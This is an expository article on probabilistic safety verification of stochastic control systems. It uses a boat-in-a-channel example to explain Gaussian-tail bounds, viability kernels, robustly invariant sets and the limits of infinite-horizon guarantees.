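# How likely a system is to stay in its safe region under random disturbances, and the Gaussian-tail bounds that certify it

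## Random disturbances and Gaussian tails

In control theory, a system is safe if its state stays inside a region designated as acceptable. A car should keep to its lane, and a drone should keep clear of the walls. Real systems also face disturbances that their designers cannot predict individually, such as gusts of wind or uneven ground. Stochastic safety verification studies how likely these random disturbances are to push a system out of its region. Its results are mostly upper bounds on that probability over a stated period, under stated assumptions about the disturbances. The probabilities are small. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) gives 99.9% as an example of the required probability of staying safe. The earlier *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen,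 2024) gives one in a million as the kind of failure probability that matters for safety-critical systems.

Control engineers have traditionally proved safety without using probabilities. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) describes this approach, in which the engineer assumes only a limit on the size of the disturbance and proves that the system stays safe under the worst sequence within that limit. This guarantee is appealing because it is absolute. But the approach tends to make controllers overly cautious, because they must leave a margin for sequences of disturbances that almost never occur. It gives no guarantee under Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, because a single shock could put the state anywhere.

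### A boat in a channel

A system with one number for its state is enough to show the parts:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + w(k), with x(0) = 0.

The state x(k) can be read as a boat's distance in metres from the middle of a channel at step k, positive to the right and negative to the left. A state is what one needs to know about the present to predict the future, apart from the disturbances still to come. The equation describes how the state changes at each step. The steering removes a tenth of the boat's offset, and then a gust w(k), the disturbance, shifts the boat by up to a metre either way. The gusts are independent and uniform on [-1, 1], so every value in that interval is equally likely. A more general model would show the steering as a separate input, but here the factor 0.9 already includes it.

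The banks lie eight metres from the middle, so the safe set C consists of the positions with |x| ≤ 8. This limit is an outside requirement, not part of the update rule. Cosner and colleagues describe a safe set with a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For the boat, this safety margin is h(x) = 8 − |x|, the distance to the nearer bank.

Given unlimited time, even a very unlikely run of gusts will eventually occur, so a probabilistic guarantee for a system like this one needs a horizon, the number of steps K for which the boat must stay off the banks. The exit probability is the chance that the boat is outside the safe set at least once within K steps. A certificate is a proof that this chance is at most some failure level p, which many papers write as δ.

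Suppose every gust takes its largest value, +1. The boat's position after k steps is then 10(1 − 0.9^k), which approaches 10 but never reaches it. The position is 7.94 at step 15 and 8.15 at step 16, so the boat hits the bank at step 16. An engineer designing for the worst case would have to reject this design. No part of the channel is a robustly invariant set, meaning a set that the system cannot leave under any disturbance within the allowed bounds.

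That run is very unlikely. At step 16 the boat can be at most 8.147 metres from the middle, so it can be past the right bank only if the sixteen gusts together fall less than 0.147 metres short of their maximum effect. For uniform gusts, we can calculate the chance exactly as the volume of a small corner of a sixteen-dimensional cube, which is about 1 in 10^26. The chance is higher at later steps because they leave more slack, but it remains very small at any single step. The worst case therefore hardly matters for a boat in random wind, and the bounds below rely entirely on this difference between what is possible and what is likely.

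### What the variance alone can prove

The starting point is Markov's inequality. If Y is never negative and a is a positive number, then

P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y] / a,

where P stands for probability and E for the expected value. The reason is simple: if Y reached a more often than this, those occasions alone would lift its average above E[Y].

For a random variable X with mean zero and variance s², applying Markov's inequality to X² gives Chebyshev's inequality, P(|X| ≥ r) ≤ s²/r². Lowering this bound to a failure level p requires a radius r = s√(1/p), which is a thousand standard deviations at p = 10⁻⁶.

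Chebyshev's inequality gives the best bound possible from the variance alone, though it looks very cautious. A variable that equals zero except once in a million times, when it jumps to plus or minus 1000s with equal chance, has variance s² and reaches the radius exactly as often as the inequality allows. A better bound requires an assumption about the tails that rules out variables like this one.

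### Sub-Gaussian variables and the Chernoff argument

The usual assumption concerns the moment generating function, E[exp(λX)], as a function of the real number λ. Expanding the exponential shows why it carries more information than the variance: the series contains the expected values of X, X², X³ and every higher power. For a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance σ², the function equals exp(λ²σ²/2). The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) define a variable X as sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if it has mean zero and

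E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ.

So X can have any distribution whose moment generating function does not exceed that of some Gaussian, and the variance of that Gaussian is the variance proxy. When the state is a vector, Liu and colleagues require the same inequality in every direction.

The Chernoff argument bounds the tail in four steps. Let r > 0 be a radius and let λ > 0 be arbitrary.

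1. Exponentiate. Because exp(λx) increases with x, the event X ≥ r is the same event as exp(λX) ≥ exp(λr).
2. Apply Markov's inequality to exp(λX), which is always positive. This gives P(X ≥ r) ≤ exp(−λr) E[exp(λX)].
3. Insert the sub-Gaussian condition. The right-hand side is then at most exp(λ²σ²/2 − λr).
4. Choose the best λ. The exponent is a parabola in λ whose lowest point lies at λ = r/σ², and its value there is −r²/(2σ²).

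Hence

P(X ≥ r) ≤ exp(−r²/2σ²).

The same steps with −X in place of X bound the other tail, and adding the two bounds gives P(|X| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−r²/2σ²). The fast decay comes from the choice of λ, which makes the function steeper as the radius grows, whereas Chebyshev's inequality uses the square for all radii.

The Chernoff bound is somewhat loose even when X is Gaussian. At five standard deviations, the one-sided bound is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, thirteen times the true probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The bound requires only a modestly larger radius, since a one-sided failure probability of 10⁻⁶ needs 5.26 standard deviations under the bound and 4.75 by exact calculation.

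A sum of independent sub-Gaussian variables is also sub-Gaussian, and for a moving system this matters more than the tail of any single shock. The moment generating function of the sum is the product of the individual moment generating functions, so the exponents in their bounds add. If each X(i) has proxy σ², the weighted sum of a(i)X(i) has proxy σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The boat's position is a weighted sum of past gusts, with powers of 0.9 as the weights, so older gusts count for less.

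Some familiar distributions, such as the Laplace distribution, are not sub-Gaussian. Laplace tails fall off like exp(−r), so the moment generating function is infinite for |λ| ≥ 1, and no variance proxy can bound it for all λ.

### Hoeffding's lemma

A mean-zero shock that always lies in an interval of width d is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy at most d²/4. Wassily Hoeffding published this result in 1963, and it removes the need to check the sub-Gaussian condition for every λ when shocks are bounded.

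*High-Dimensional Statistics* proves this by bounding ψ(λ), the logarithm of E[exp(λX)]. At λ = 0, ψ is zero, and its first derivative is zero because X has mean zero. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution that favours large values when λ is positive and small values when λ is negative. X stays in the same interval under this distribution, so it is never more than d/2 from the midpoint and its variance is at most d²/4. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²d²/8, which is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ² = d²/4.

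The lemma doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It gives a Gaussian tail bound for mean-zero gusts even when their distribution is far from Gaussian, for example when it is lopsided or has only two values. For the boat, d = 2, so the proxy of one gust is at most 1.

Hoeffding's lemma is general because it doesn't use the actual variance, so its proxy can be larger than necessary. The value 1 is exactly right for a gust that is always +1 or −1 with equal chance, whose variance is also 1. A uniform gust has variance 1/3. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, study the smallest proxy that a given distribution allows. It is never below the variance, and for some distributions, including the uniform, the two are equal. The uniform distribution's moment generating function on [-1, 1] is the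 sum of λ^(2j)/(2j+1)!, and each term is at most the matching term in the series for exp(λ²/6). The proxy of one uniform gust is therefore 1/3, a third of what Hoeffding's lemma gives. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025) proves that evenly spaced, equally likely values, such as a digital device might produce, also have a proxy equal to their variance.

The variance is not always a safe substitute for the proxy, because it can be much too small when shocks are rare and large. Arbel and colleagues give a symmetric counterexample in which the shock is usually zero and occasionally +1 or −1. If the shock is nonzero one time in a hundred, the variance is 0.01, but the smallest valid proxy is about 0.094, more than nine times as large. The 2025 paper comes with a Python package that finds the smallest proxy numerically for distributions without a convenient formula.

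### The radius at small failure levels

Gaussian-tail bounds have no advantage for a single gust, because the gust never exceeds 1 and the Chernoff radius at p = 10⁻⁶ is about 3. They improve on the worst case when many shocks accumulate. If the boat drifts without steering, the factor 0.9 becomes 1, and its position after 100 steps is the plain sum of 100 gusts, which is at worst 100 metres from the middle. The table gives the distance from the middle that each method guarantees at the hundredth step alone, counting both sides.

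| Failure level p | Variance only | Gaussian tail, proxy 1 per gust (Hoeffding) | Gaussian tail, proxy 1/3 per gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 57.7 | 32.6 | 18.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 577 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5,774 | 53.9 | 31.1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 182,574 | 65.4 | 37.8 |

From the second row down, the variance-only radius is useless because it exceeds 100 metres, the farthest the boat can drift in any weather. Both Gaussian-tail radii stay well below that limit and grow only slightly as the requirement gets stricter. Going from one failure in a million to one in a billion adds about seven metres in the last column.

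The radius grows like √(1/p) when the bound uses only the variance, and like √ln(1/p) when it uses a Gaussian tail. At p = 10⁻⁶ these expressions equal 1000 and about 3.7. Liu and colleagues make this comparison in their 2024 paper, although they print 2.6 for the second number, which does not match the natural logarithm in the formula. The comparison matters because the standard argument for nonlinear systems used only the expected squared distance from the undisturbed path and so gave the √(1/p) radius, while linear systems already had the better one. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) proves the same improvement for systems in continuous time.

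The advantage can vanish at mild failure levels. For the shock that occurs one time in a hundred, the large proxy cancels the benefit of the faster tail until p falls to about 0.01, so the variance-only radius is smaller above that level. The choice of method is unsettled even for linear systems. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) considers linear systems whose coefficients are uncertain. In its numerical examples, bounds from moment generating functions can be less conservative than bounds from the covariance, and which version of the method does better depends on the probability level.

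## Safe sets, viability kernels and robustly invariant sets

The update rule for the boat in the previous section included steering that pulled it back towards the middle of the channel. Many systems instead drift away from the middle unless a controller acts. In such a system, a state can be inside the safe set even though no control action can stop the system from leaving it later. The phrase "viability region" is ambiguous because it can mean the states that are acceptable now, the states from which a controller can keep the system acceptable, or the states from which it can do so against any disturbance. A small example shows the difference.

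### One system, three regions

Let the boat now follow

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The factor 1.2 describes a current that carries the boat a fifth farther from the middle at each step. The steering control u can move the boat at most 1 metre per step in either direction, and the gust w can move it at most 0.5 metres. The safe set is |x| ≤ 10.

Suppose first that there are no gusts. Steering as hard as possible towards the middle, with u = −1, takes a boat from x > 0 to 1.2x − 1, which is at most x exactly when x ≤ 5. At 5 the steering and the current cancel. Beyond 5 the current is stronger, and even with full steering the boat's distance past 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. The same holds on the left, so the viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of controls keeps the boat safe forever, is |x| ≤ 5.

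A boat at 6 is therefore inside the safe set, but steering cannot keep it there. With full steering throughout, its positions are 6.20, 6.44, 6.73, 7.07, 7.49, 7.99, 8.58, 9.30 and then 10.16, which is outside the safe set at step nine. Its safety margin is four metres at the start, and an alarm triggered only by a negative margin would not sound until step nine.

Now suppose that the gusts always blow outwards at full strength. Full steering takes the boat from x to 1.2x − 0.5, which is no farther out than x when x ≤ 2.5. The largest robustly invariant set is therefore |x| ≤ 2.5. The steering rule u = −0.4x keeps the boat in this set because it turns the update into 0.8x + w, and 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the boat starts at 3, the worst gusts can push it out of the safe set in fifteen steps, however it steers.

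Neither calculation uses the width of the safe set. Moving the banks from 10 metres to 100 would leave both smaller regions unchanged, and the boat starting at 6 metres would still hit the bank, at step 25 instead of step 9. But if gusts can exceed about 0.83 metres, no robustly invariant set remains, because a single gust can carry the boat from the middle to a place where the steering cannot hold it against later gusts.

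For a system that is harder to solve directly, one can find the kernel by trimming the safe set. One deletes every state from which no control keeps the next state in the set, then repeats this with the states that remain. In the example, the edge moves from 10 to 9.17, then 8.47, and approaches 5. It is at 6.16 after eight rounds and 5.97 after nine, so the starting point 6 is deleted in the ninth round, which matches the boat's eight safe steps from there. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, give an algorithm for the kernel in continuous time.

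### Ashby's survival limits and Aubin's kernel

Biologists used such regions before control engineers did. In *Design for a Brain*, first published in 1952, the cybernetician Ross Ashby wanted a definition of survival that an observer could check. He proposed that an animal stays alive as long as its path "takes no essential variable outside given limits", where the limits are physiological. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a fall from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury is quickly fatal, whereas cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial. Ashby's limits define a safe set in the sense used here, since they separate living states from dead ones without regard to what happens next.

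In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) start from Ashby's limits. They call the set of all living states the viability region and add the missing division between states from which the organism survives indefinitely and states that lead to death in finite time. Their models are differential equations without noise or a free choice of control, so the surviving states form the model's viability kernel. They also distinguish dying, a process inside the region, from death, the moment when the state crosses its boundary. The boat at 6 is dying in this sense. An organism can die even if its equations, continued past the boundary, would bring it back to a healthy equilibrium, so the usual analysis of where a system eventually settles can give the wrong answer about survival.

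Jean-Pierre Aubin developed the general theory. It began in 1976, according to Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) in *Viability Theory*, as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. They represent chance by a differential inclusion, x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)), where F(x) is the set of velocities the system can have at state x. They represent necessity by requiring x(t) to stay in a set K at all times (here K is a set, not the horizon). The viability kernel of K is the set of starting states from which at least one path stays in K forever. Aubin (1988), in *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions*, proves that a closed set contains a largest closed subset with this property.

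Requiring "at least one path" to stay in K makes sense when a controller can pick the path, but nobody controls the gusts. Aubin and colleagues therefore also study the states from which every path stays in K. They call uncontrolled disturbances "tyches", after the Greek word for chance. A robustly invariant set combines both requirements: from any state in the set, some choice of steering keeps the system in the set, whatever sequence of gusts occurs.

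A local test shows whether a set is its own kernel. Aubin and Cellina (1982) present it in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* as an extension of Nagumo's theorem on ordinary differential equations. Under regularity conditions on F, every state in K has a path that stays in K if and only if, at every state in K, at least one available velocity does not point out of K. Only the boundary needs checking, because no velocity points out of K at an interior point. For a continuous-time version of the boat, x′ = 0.2x + u, the lowest velocity at x = 10 is 2 − 1 = 1, which points outwards, so the safe set fails the test. At x = 5 the lowest velocity is zero, and the set |x| ≤ 5 passes.

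Aubin and Cellina had in mind economies and biological populations, which nobody steers towards an optimum with full knowledge of the future. Their theory therefore describes what is possible and has little to do with probability. For the boat, it leaves a wide gap between 2.5, where safety is certain, and 5, where safety depends on the gusts not being too unfavourable.

### The stochastic viability kernel

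Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, attach a probability to the viability kernel. Their stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β is the set of starting states from which some control rule has probability at least β of keeping the system in the safe set at every step up to the horizon. The rule may choose each control after seeing the current state. In terms of the exit probability p, β is 1 − p.

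Finding this set means finding the highest achievable probability of staying safe from each state. Let V(k, x) be that probability for a system that is at x at step k, with the horizon at step K. If the disturbances are independent and have the same distribution at each step, one can calculate V backwards:

1. At the horizon, V(K, x) is 1 if x is in the safe set and 0 if it is not.
2. At each earlier step, V(k, x) is 0 if x is outside the safe set. Otherwise it is the maximum, over the allowed controls u, of E[V(k+1, f(x, u, w))], where f gives the next state and the average is over the disturbance w.

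This is dynamic programming, and the second line holds because the future after step k+1 depends on the past only through the state at that step, so the best plan from there is the same however the system reached it. The stochastic viability kernel is the set of x with V(0, x) ≥ β, and the maximizing controls give the best rule. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) confirms that a controller cannot raise the probability of staying safe by remembering earlier states or randomizing its choices.

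Doyen and De Lara illustrate the recursion with a state that must stay in {−1, 0, 1}. At each step the control must move the state one unit left or right, and a disturbance may move it another unit, with a 1% chance in each direction. From either edge the controller steps back to 0, and no disturbance can push the state out. From 0 it has to step to an edge, and there is a 1% chance that the disturbance pushes the same way and takes the state out of the set. They report a 67% chance of staying in the set for 40 steps from a start at 0, but this appears to be a mistake. Their transition matrix keeps the state at 0 after a step without a disturbance, although the control must have moved it. The state is at 0, and so exposed to the 1% risk, only about every second step, and the recursion gives about 82%, close to 0.99²⁰.

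*Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) credits a 2008 paper by Abate and colleagues with the dynamic-programming solution for systems that mix continuous and discrete states. It also warns that the calculation can overstate safety if the controller has only noisy measurements but is assumed to know the state exactly.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) notes that nonlinear stochastic systems typically have no closed-form answer, so a computer has to work out V numerically. The direct method stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per coordinate, a system with one coordinate needs 100 values and a system with six needs 10¹². A simple drone model has twelve coordinates (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate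 of rotation) and needs 10²⁴. The computer must compare the controls and average over the disturbances at every grid point, for every step of the horizon.

### The boat at each confidence level

The boat is simple enough to solve by hand, even for unlimited time, if the gusts are independent and uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose it starts to the right of 2.5 and steers with u = −1 until it is back within 2.5. Its distance past 5, e = x − 5, follows e(k+1) = 1.2 e(k) + w(k), and so

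e(k) = 1.2^k [e(0) + w(0)/1.2 + w(1)/1.2² + … + w(k−1)/1.2^k].

Each gust in the bracket has less weight than the one before, so the gust terms add up to a finite random number S. If e(0) + S is positive, the boat's distance past 5 eventually grows without limit and the boat is lost. If it is negative, the boat gets back to 2.5, and the steering can hold it there forever. The chance of staying safe forever from x is therefore P(S ≤ 5 − x). This agrees with the general observation in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that when the safe set contains a part the system never leaves, the chance of staying safe forever is the chance of reaching that part safely.

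The table gives the resulting regions. Its last column shows the Chernoff bound from the previous section applied to S, with the exact variance proxy of 1/12 for each gust.

| Chance of staying safe forever | Largest starting distance, exact distribution | Largest starting distance, Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 99.9999% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 2.5 | none |

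A boat that starts at exactly 5, the edge of the noise-free viability kernel, has an even chance of being lost, because S is as likely to be positive as negative. At 6, where the boat would certainly be lost without noise, favorable gusts save it a little less than 1% of the time. An engineer who treated the noise-free kernel as the region to defend would therefore accept far too much risk near its edge.

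The Chernoff column needs no grid, but the region it certifies is smaller than the true one and, at one failure in a million, only slightly larger than the worst-case region. With the cruder variance proxy of 1/4 from Hoeffding's lemma, the certified distance at that level falls to about 1.0, which is worse than the 2.5 that holds with certainty. The current magnifies the early gusts so much that only a few gusts matter, too few for a Gaussian-tail bound to improve much on the worst case.

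At 100% confidence, the stochastic kernel coincides with the robustly invariant set in this example. Doyen and De Lara show that the two notions agree whenever the possible sequences of disturbances can be listed one by one and each has a positive probability. Any sequence that breaks the constraint then lowers the probability of staying safe below 1. In general, the two notions only nearly agree, because a worst-case analysis also counts disturbances that have probability zero. If the specification allowed gusts of 0.5 but the real ones never exceeded 0.3, the robustly invariant set would still end at 2.5, whereas the boat could start from 3.5 and stay safe with probability 1. With Gaussian gusts, no starting point would reach 100% confidence.

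### Diffusions that never leave a set

Some systems with Gaussian noise do stay in a set with certainty. They are diffusions, the continuous-time systems

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, b is the drift, and σ determines the strength and direction of the noise at each state. Certainty is possible here because σ can depend on the state and vanish where it would do harm.

Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand (2016), in *Stochastic invariance of closed sets with non-Lipschitz coefficients*, give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a closed set to be invariant, under continuity, growth and smoothness assumptions. At every boundary point, the noise must have no component across the boundary, and the drift, after a correction for the noise, must not point outwards. The first condition is necessary because, over a short time t, Brownian motion moves the state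 by about √t and the drift moves it by about t (0.01 and 0.0001 when t is 0.0001), so no finite drift can counteract noise across the boundary.

The correction to the drift is easiest to see on a disc of radius 1. Suppose the noise acts only along the circle, with strength s. A small step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside it, so even this noise pushes the state outwards on average. The drift must point inwards at a speed of at least s²/2 to offset this.

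A standard example from finance is the square-root process, dX = b(X) dt + η√X dW, which should never become negative. Its noise vanishes at zero, and Abi Jaber and colleagues recover the correct condition for it to stay nonnegative, b(0) ≥ 0. An earlier theorem by Da Prato and Frankowska did not cover this process because the square root has no derivative at zero. Gasanenko's *On invariance of domains with smooth boundaries* (2005) gives sufficient conditions of the same kind for such domains, and *Stochastic invariance in infinite dimension beyond Lipschitz coefficients* (2026) extends the theory to infinite dimensions.

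These conditions amount to a worst-case guarantee. Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues (2007), in *Another proof for the equivalence between invariance of closed sets*, replace the noise with an input v(t) of any size that an opponent could choose. They show that the noisy system stays in a closed set with probability 1 if and only if the system with the opponent's input stays there for every v(t). Few vehicles could meet this condition, because disturbances usually persist near the edge of the safe set, as wind does when a boat nears the bank.

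### The choice of region

All of these results take the safe set as given. If that set is badly chosen, even a correct certificate does not show that the system is safe. Ashby conceded that an animal's variables do not divide sharply into essential and inessential ones, and that changing the region can change whether a path counts as stable. Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, describes two options for a system that is about to cross the boundary, which are to find another control or to enlarge the region. Enlarging the region may be reasonable when the boundary is a rule that an economy can relax, but not when it is a physical limit, such as a riverbank that a boat must avoid.

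Ashby's method for finding the essential variables was to disturb members of a species in many ways and observe which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal is no longer what it was. This gives the limits a factual basis, but it requires many individuals and a willingness to lose some, and the builder of a single expensive machine has neither.

Leaving out a variable is probably a more serious mistake than misplacing a limit. In McShaffrey and Beer's construction, the viability region extends indefinitely along every unconstrained variable. The boat's safe set restricts only its position, so a controller could satisfy the certificate while using up the fuel or throwing the passengers about.

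A misplaced limit can also lead to the wrong choice of controller. Suppose the boat uses the rule u = −0.4x, which is proven to keep it from ever passing 2.5 metres, and a survey later finds rocks just beyond 2 metres. The proof is still correct, but an outward gust of 0.5 would take the boat from 2 metres to 2.1 and onto the rocks. With full steering, the same gust would have left it at 1.9, so a controller designed for the real limit could have kept the boat clear in any permitted weather.

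## What staying in the region can mean

Staying in a given safe set can mean several things. "The system is safe with 99% probability" can mean that it has a 99% chance of being inside the set at any given step, or that it has a 99% chance of never leaving within the horizon. Engineers also use the expected time until the first exit and the long-run share of time spent inside. A system can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

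### Two systems that are outside 1% of the time

Suppose a "scattered" system is outside its safe set at each step with probability 1%, independently of every other step. At each step, a "clustered" system has a 1 in 99,000 chance of leaving the set if it is inside and a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning if it is outside. On average, it makes one excursion of 1,000 steps in every 100,000. The table compares the two systems when both start inside.

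| | Scattered system | Clustered system |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time outside | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of leaving within 1,000 steps | 99.996% | 1.0% |
| Expected time to first exit | 100 steps | 99,000 steps |
| Average length of an excursion | 1.01 steps | 1,000 steps |

Which system is safer depends on what happens when it leaves the region. If a single exit is fatal, as when a boat hits rocks, the clustered system is far better. For a refrigerator, the scattered system is better, because food survives one warm moment but spoils after a thousand in a row.

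Control engineers write such requirements as chance constraints. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish individual constraints, which limit the chance of a violation at the next step, from joint constraints, which limit the chance of any violation along the whole path. Engineers usually connect the two with Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. To guarantee a 1% exit probability over 1,000 steps this way, they must keep the chance of being outside at or below 0.001% at every step. This method can be very cautious because the sum counts every step of a long excursion. For the clustered system, the sum over 1,000 steps is about 3.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability whose true value is 0.01. Cordiano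 and colleagues count only the first violation. The events "the first violation happens at step t" are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to exactly the exit probability.

The expected time to first exit has a different weakness, since a long average does not rule out an early exit. A machine that fails immediately 1% of the time and otherwise runs for a million steps has an expected lifetime of about 990,000 steps.

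### Why guarantees over unlimited time usually fail

Consider the system

x(k+1) = u + w,

where w is a standard Gaussian disturbance and the safe set is |x| < 1. The controller here is as powerful as one could ask for, since it can choose any u and so aim the next state anywhere. The best it can do is to aim at the middle, with u = 0, and the disturbance still carries the state out of the safe set about 32% of the time. The chance of surviving ten steps is 2.2%, and the chance of surviving a hundred is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

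A wider safe set delays the exit but does not prevent it. With |x| < 5, the chance of failure per step falls to about 6 in ten million, and the expected time to first exit is 1.7 million steps. A controller that runs a hundred times a second takes that many steps in under five hours.

If the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at least some constant c > 0 from every state in the set, then the chance of staying for k steps is at most (1 − c)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. The system is therefore certain to leave eventually. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives this as the reason for using a finite horizon when the safe set is bounded and disturbances are unbounded.

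Bounded disturbances do not always keep a system in its safe region forever. The boat with banks at 8 metres is also certain to hit a bank eventually, even though its gusts never exceed 1 metre. But applying the Chernoff bound at each step and combining the results with Boole's inequality shows that its probability of hitting a bank in the first thousand steps is at most about 1 in 40,000.

A 2021 paper on stochastic control wrongly claimed that a system stays safe forever with probability 1 if its controller keeps the average rate of change of the safety margin h at or above −h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim with plain Brownian motion. Take h(x) = x, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0. The average rate of change is zero, which is at least −h throughout the safe set, but Brownian motion from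 any positive start eventually goes below zero. The faulty proof used induction over the time intervals between crossings of a threshold. Once Brownian motion reaches the threshold, it immediately crosses it infinitely often, so the intervals all shrink to that instant and the induction covers no later time. The 2023 paper also lists five papers that had used the 2021 result.

If the noise keeps a constant strength s near the boundary, a controller can make the claim true by pushing the system back into the safe set with a drift of s²/(2h), where h is the margin to the boundary. This drift grows without limit as the margin shrinks. A drift proportional to 1/√h does too, but it grows too slowly, and the system still has a positive chance of reaching the boundary. No real motor can supply unlimited force, so most physical systems cannot prevent an exit this way.

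Unlimited time also magnifies errors in the model. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on the one-step error does not, in general, extend to an infinite horizon. Suppose the model has no chance of leaving the region, but the real system has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step. Over a thousand steps, the model's probability of staying is too high by only about one in a million, but over an infinite horizon it is 1 when the true probability is 0.

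### When an unlimited guarantee is possible

Robustly invariant sets are the main exception. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that they are the only one under its assumptions. The paper assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded, that the next state depends continuously on the present state and the disturbance, and that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that each draw lies in a closed, bounded set and has a positive chance of landing near any point of that set. Under these assumptions, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robustly invariant set.

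If the safe set contains a robustly invariant set, a system that starts in that invariant set never leaves it. Suppose instead that the safe set contains no such set. Then from every safe state, some finite sequence of disturbances drives the system out. By continuity, all nearby sequences do the same, and together they have positive probability. Because the safe set is closed and bounded, we can choose a number of steps N and a probability c > 0 so that, from every safe state, the system leaves within N steps with probability at least c. The chance of staying for N steps is then at most 1 − c, the chance of staying for 2N steps is at most (1 − c)², and the chance of staying falls to zero as the number of steps grows.

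*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) had already reached a similar conclusion for processes with a controller. It used absorbing sets, which a process never leaves once inside, in place of the robustly invariant set. The boat in a current is an example, with |x| ≤ 2.5 as its robustly invariant set. Wu and colleagues base a method on the theorem. They compute a robustly invariant set from the limits of the disturbance alone, then use sampled disturbances to certify the chance of reaching it safely within a finite time.

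The disturbance need not be bounded if its effect fades. Cordiano and colleagues give a condition for this, and a small example shows how it works. Let

x(k+1) = (0.5 + 0.5 w(k)) x(k),

with w standard Gaussian and the safe set |x| ≤ 1. The noise multiplies the state, so it weakens as the system nears zero. The expected value of x² halves at each step, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. From a start at 0.1, Markov's inequality bounds the chance of being outside at step k by 0.01 × 0.5^k. These bounds add up to 0.01 over all steps, so the system has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving, even though each disturbance can take any value. The single point zero is robustly invariant here. Cordiano and colleagues note that a similar argument works for additive noise whose variance decays over time, in which case no fixed set need be invariant.

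### Stability under fading and persistent noise

This example is stable in probability, a concept that Rafail Khasminskii and Harold Kushner developed in the 1960s by extending Aleksandr Lyapunov's theory of stability to random systems. Teel, Hespanha and Subbaraman (2012) define it for discrete time in *A converse Lyapunov theorem for asymptotic stability in probability*. An equilibrium is stable in probability if, for every distance r > 0 and every probability q > 0, there is a distance d > 0 such that a system starting within d of the equilibrium has at most a probability q of ever going farther than r from it. In the example, d = r√q is small enough. If the system also comes arbitrarily close to the equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting state, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable in probability.

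The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls in expectation at every step unless the system is at the equilibrium. In the example, x² is such a function. Teel and colleagues prove the converse, that under mild regularity conditions every system with this kind of global stability has a continuous Lyapunov function, though their theorem does not make it easy to find.

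"Ever" in the definition means over unlimited time, so the notion fails when noise persists at the equilibrium. A system that starts exactly there is knocked away by the first disturbance and, given long enough, goes beyond any fixed distance if the noise is Gaussian. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025), in *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems*, use noise-to-state stability for this case. For every failure level p there must be functions β and γ such that, at each time t, with probability at least 1 − p,

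size of the state at t ≤ β(size at the start, t) + γ(noise intensity).

The β term fades as time passes, and γ grows from zero with the intensity of the noise. So the system forgets its start and settles near the equilibrium, in a neighbourhood whose size depends on the noise. The continuous-time system

dX = −X dt + ε dW

is a simple case. At each time, with 99% probability, |X(t)| is at most |X(0)|e^(−t) + 1.82ε.

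Cui and colleagues informally describe the property as trajectories entering such a neighbourhood and remaining there with high probability. Their formal definition is weaker because it applies to each time t separately rather than to the whole path. The system above satisfies this definition but still eventually leaves every bounded region. They also define two weaker versions. Small-covariance stability requires the bound only when the noise intensity is below some threshold. Integral stability replaces the γ term with a total that accumulates over time, so under constant noise the permitted region keeps growing and the guarantee provides little information about the distant future.

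### Exit times when the noise is small

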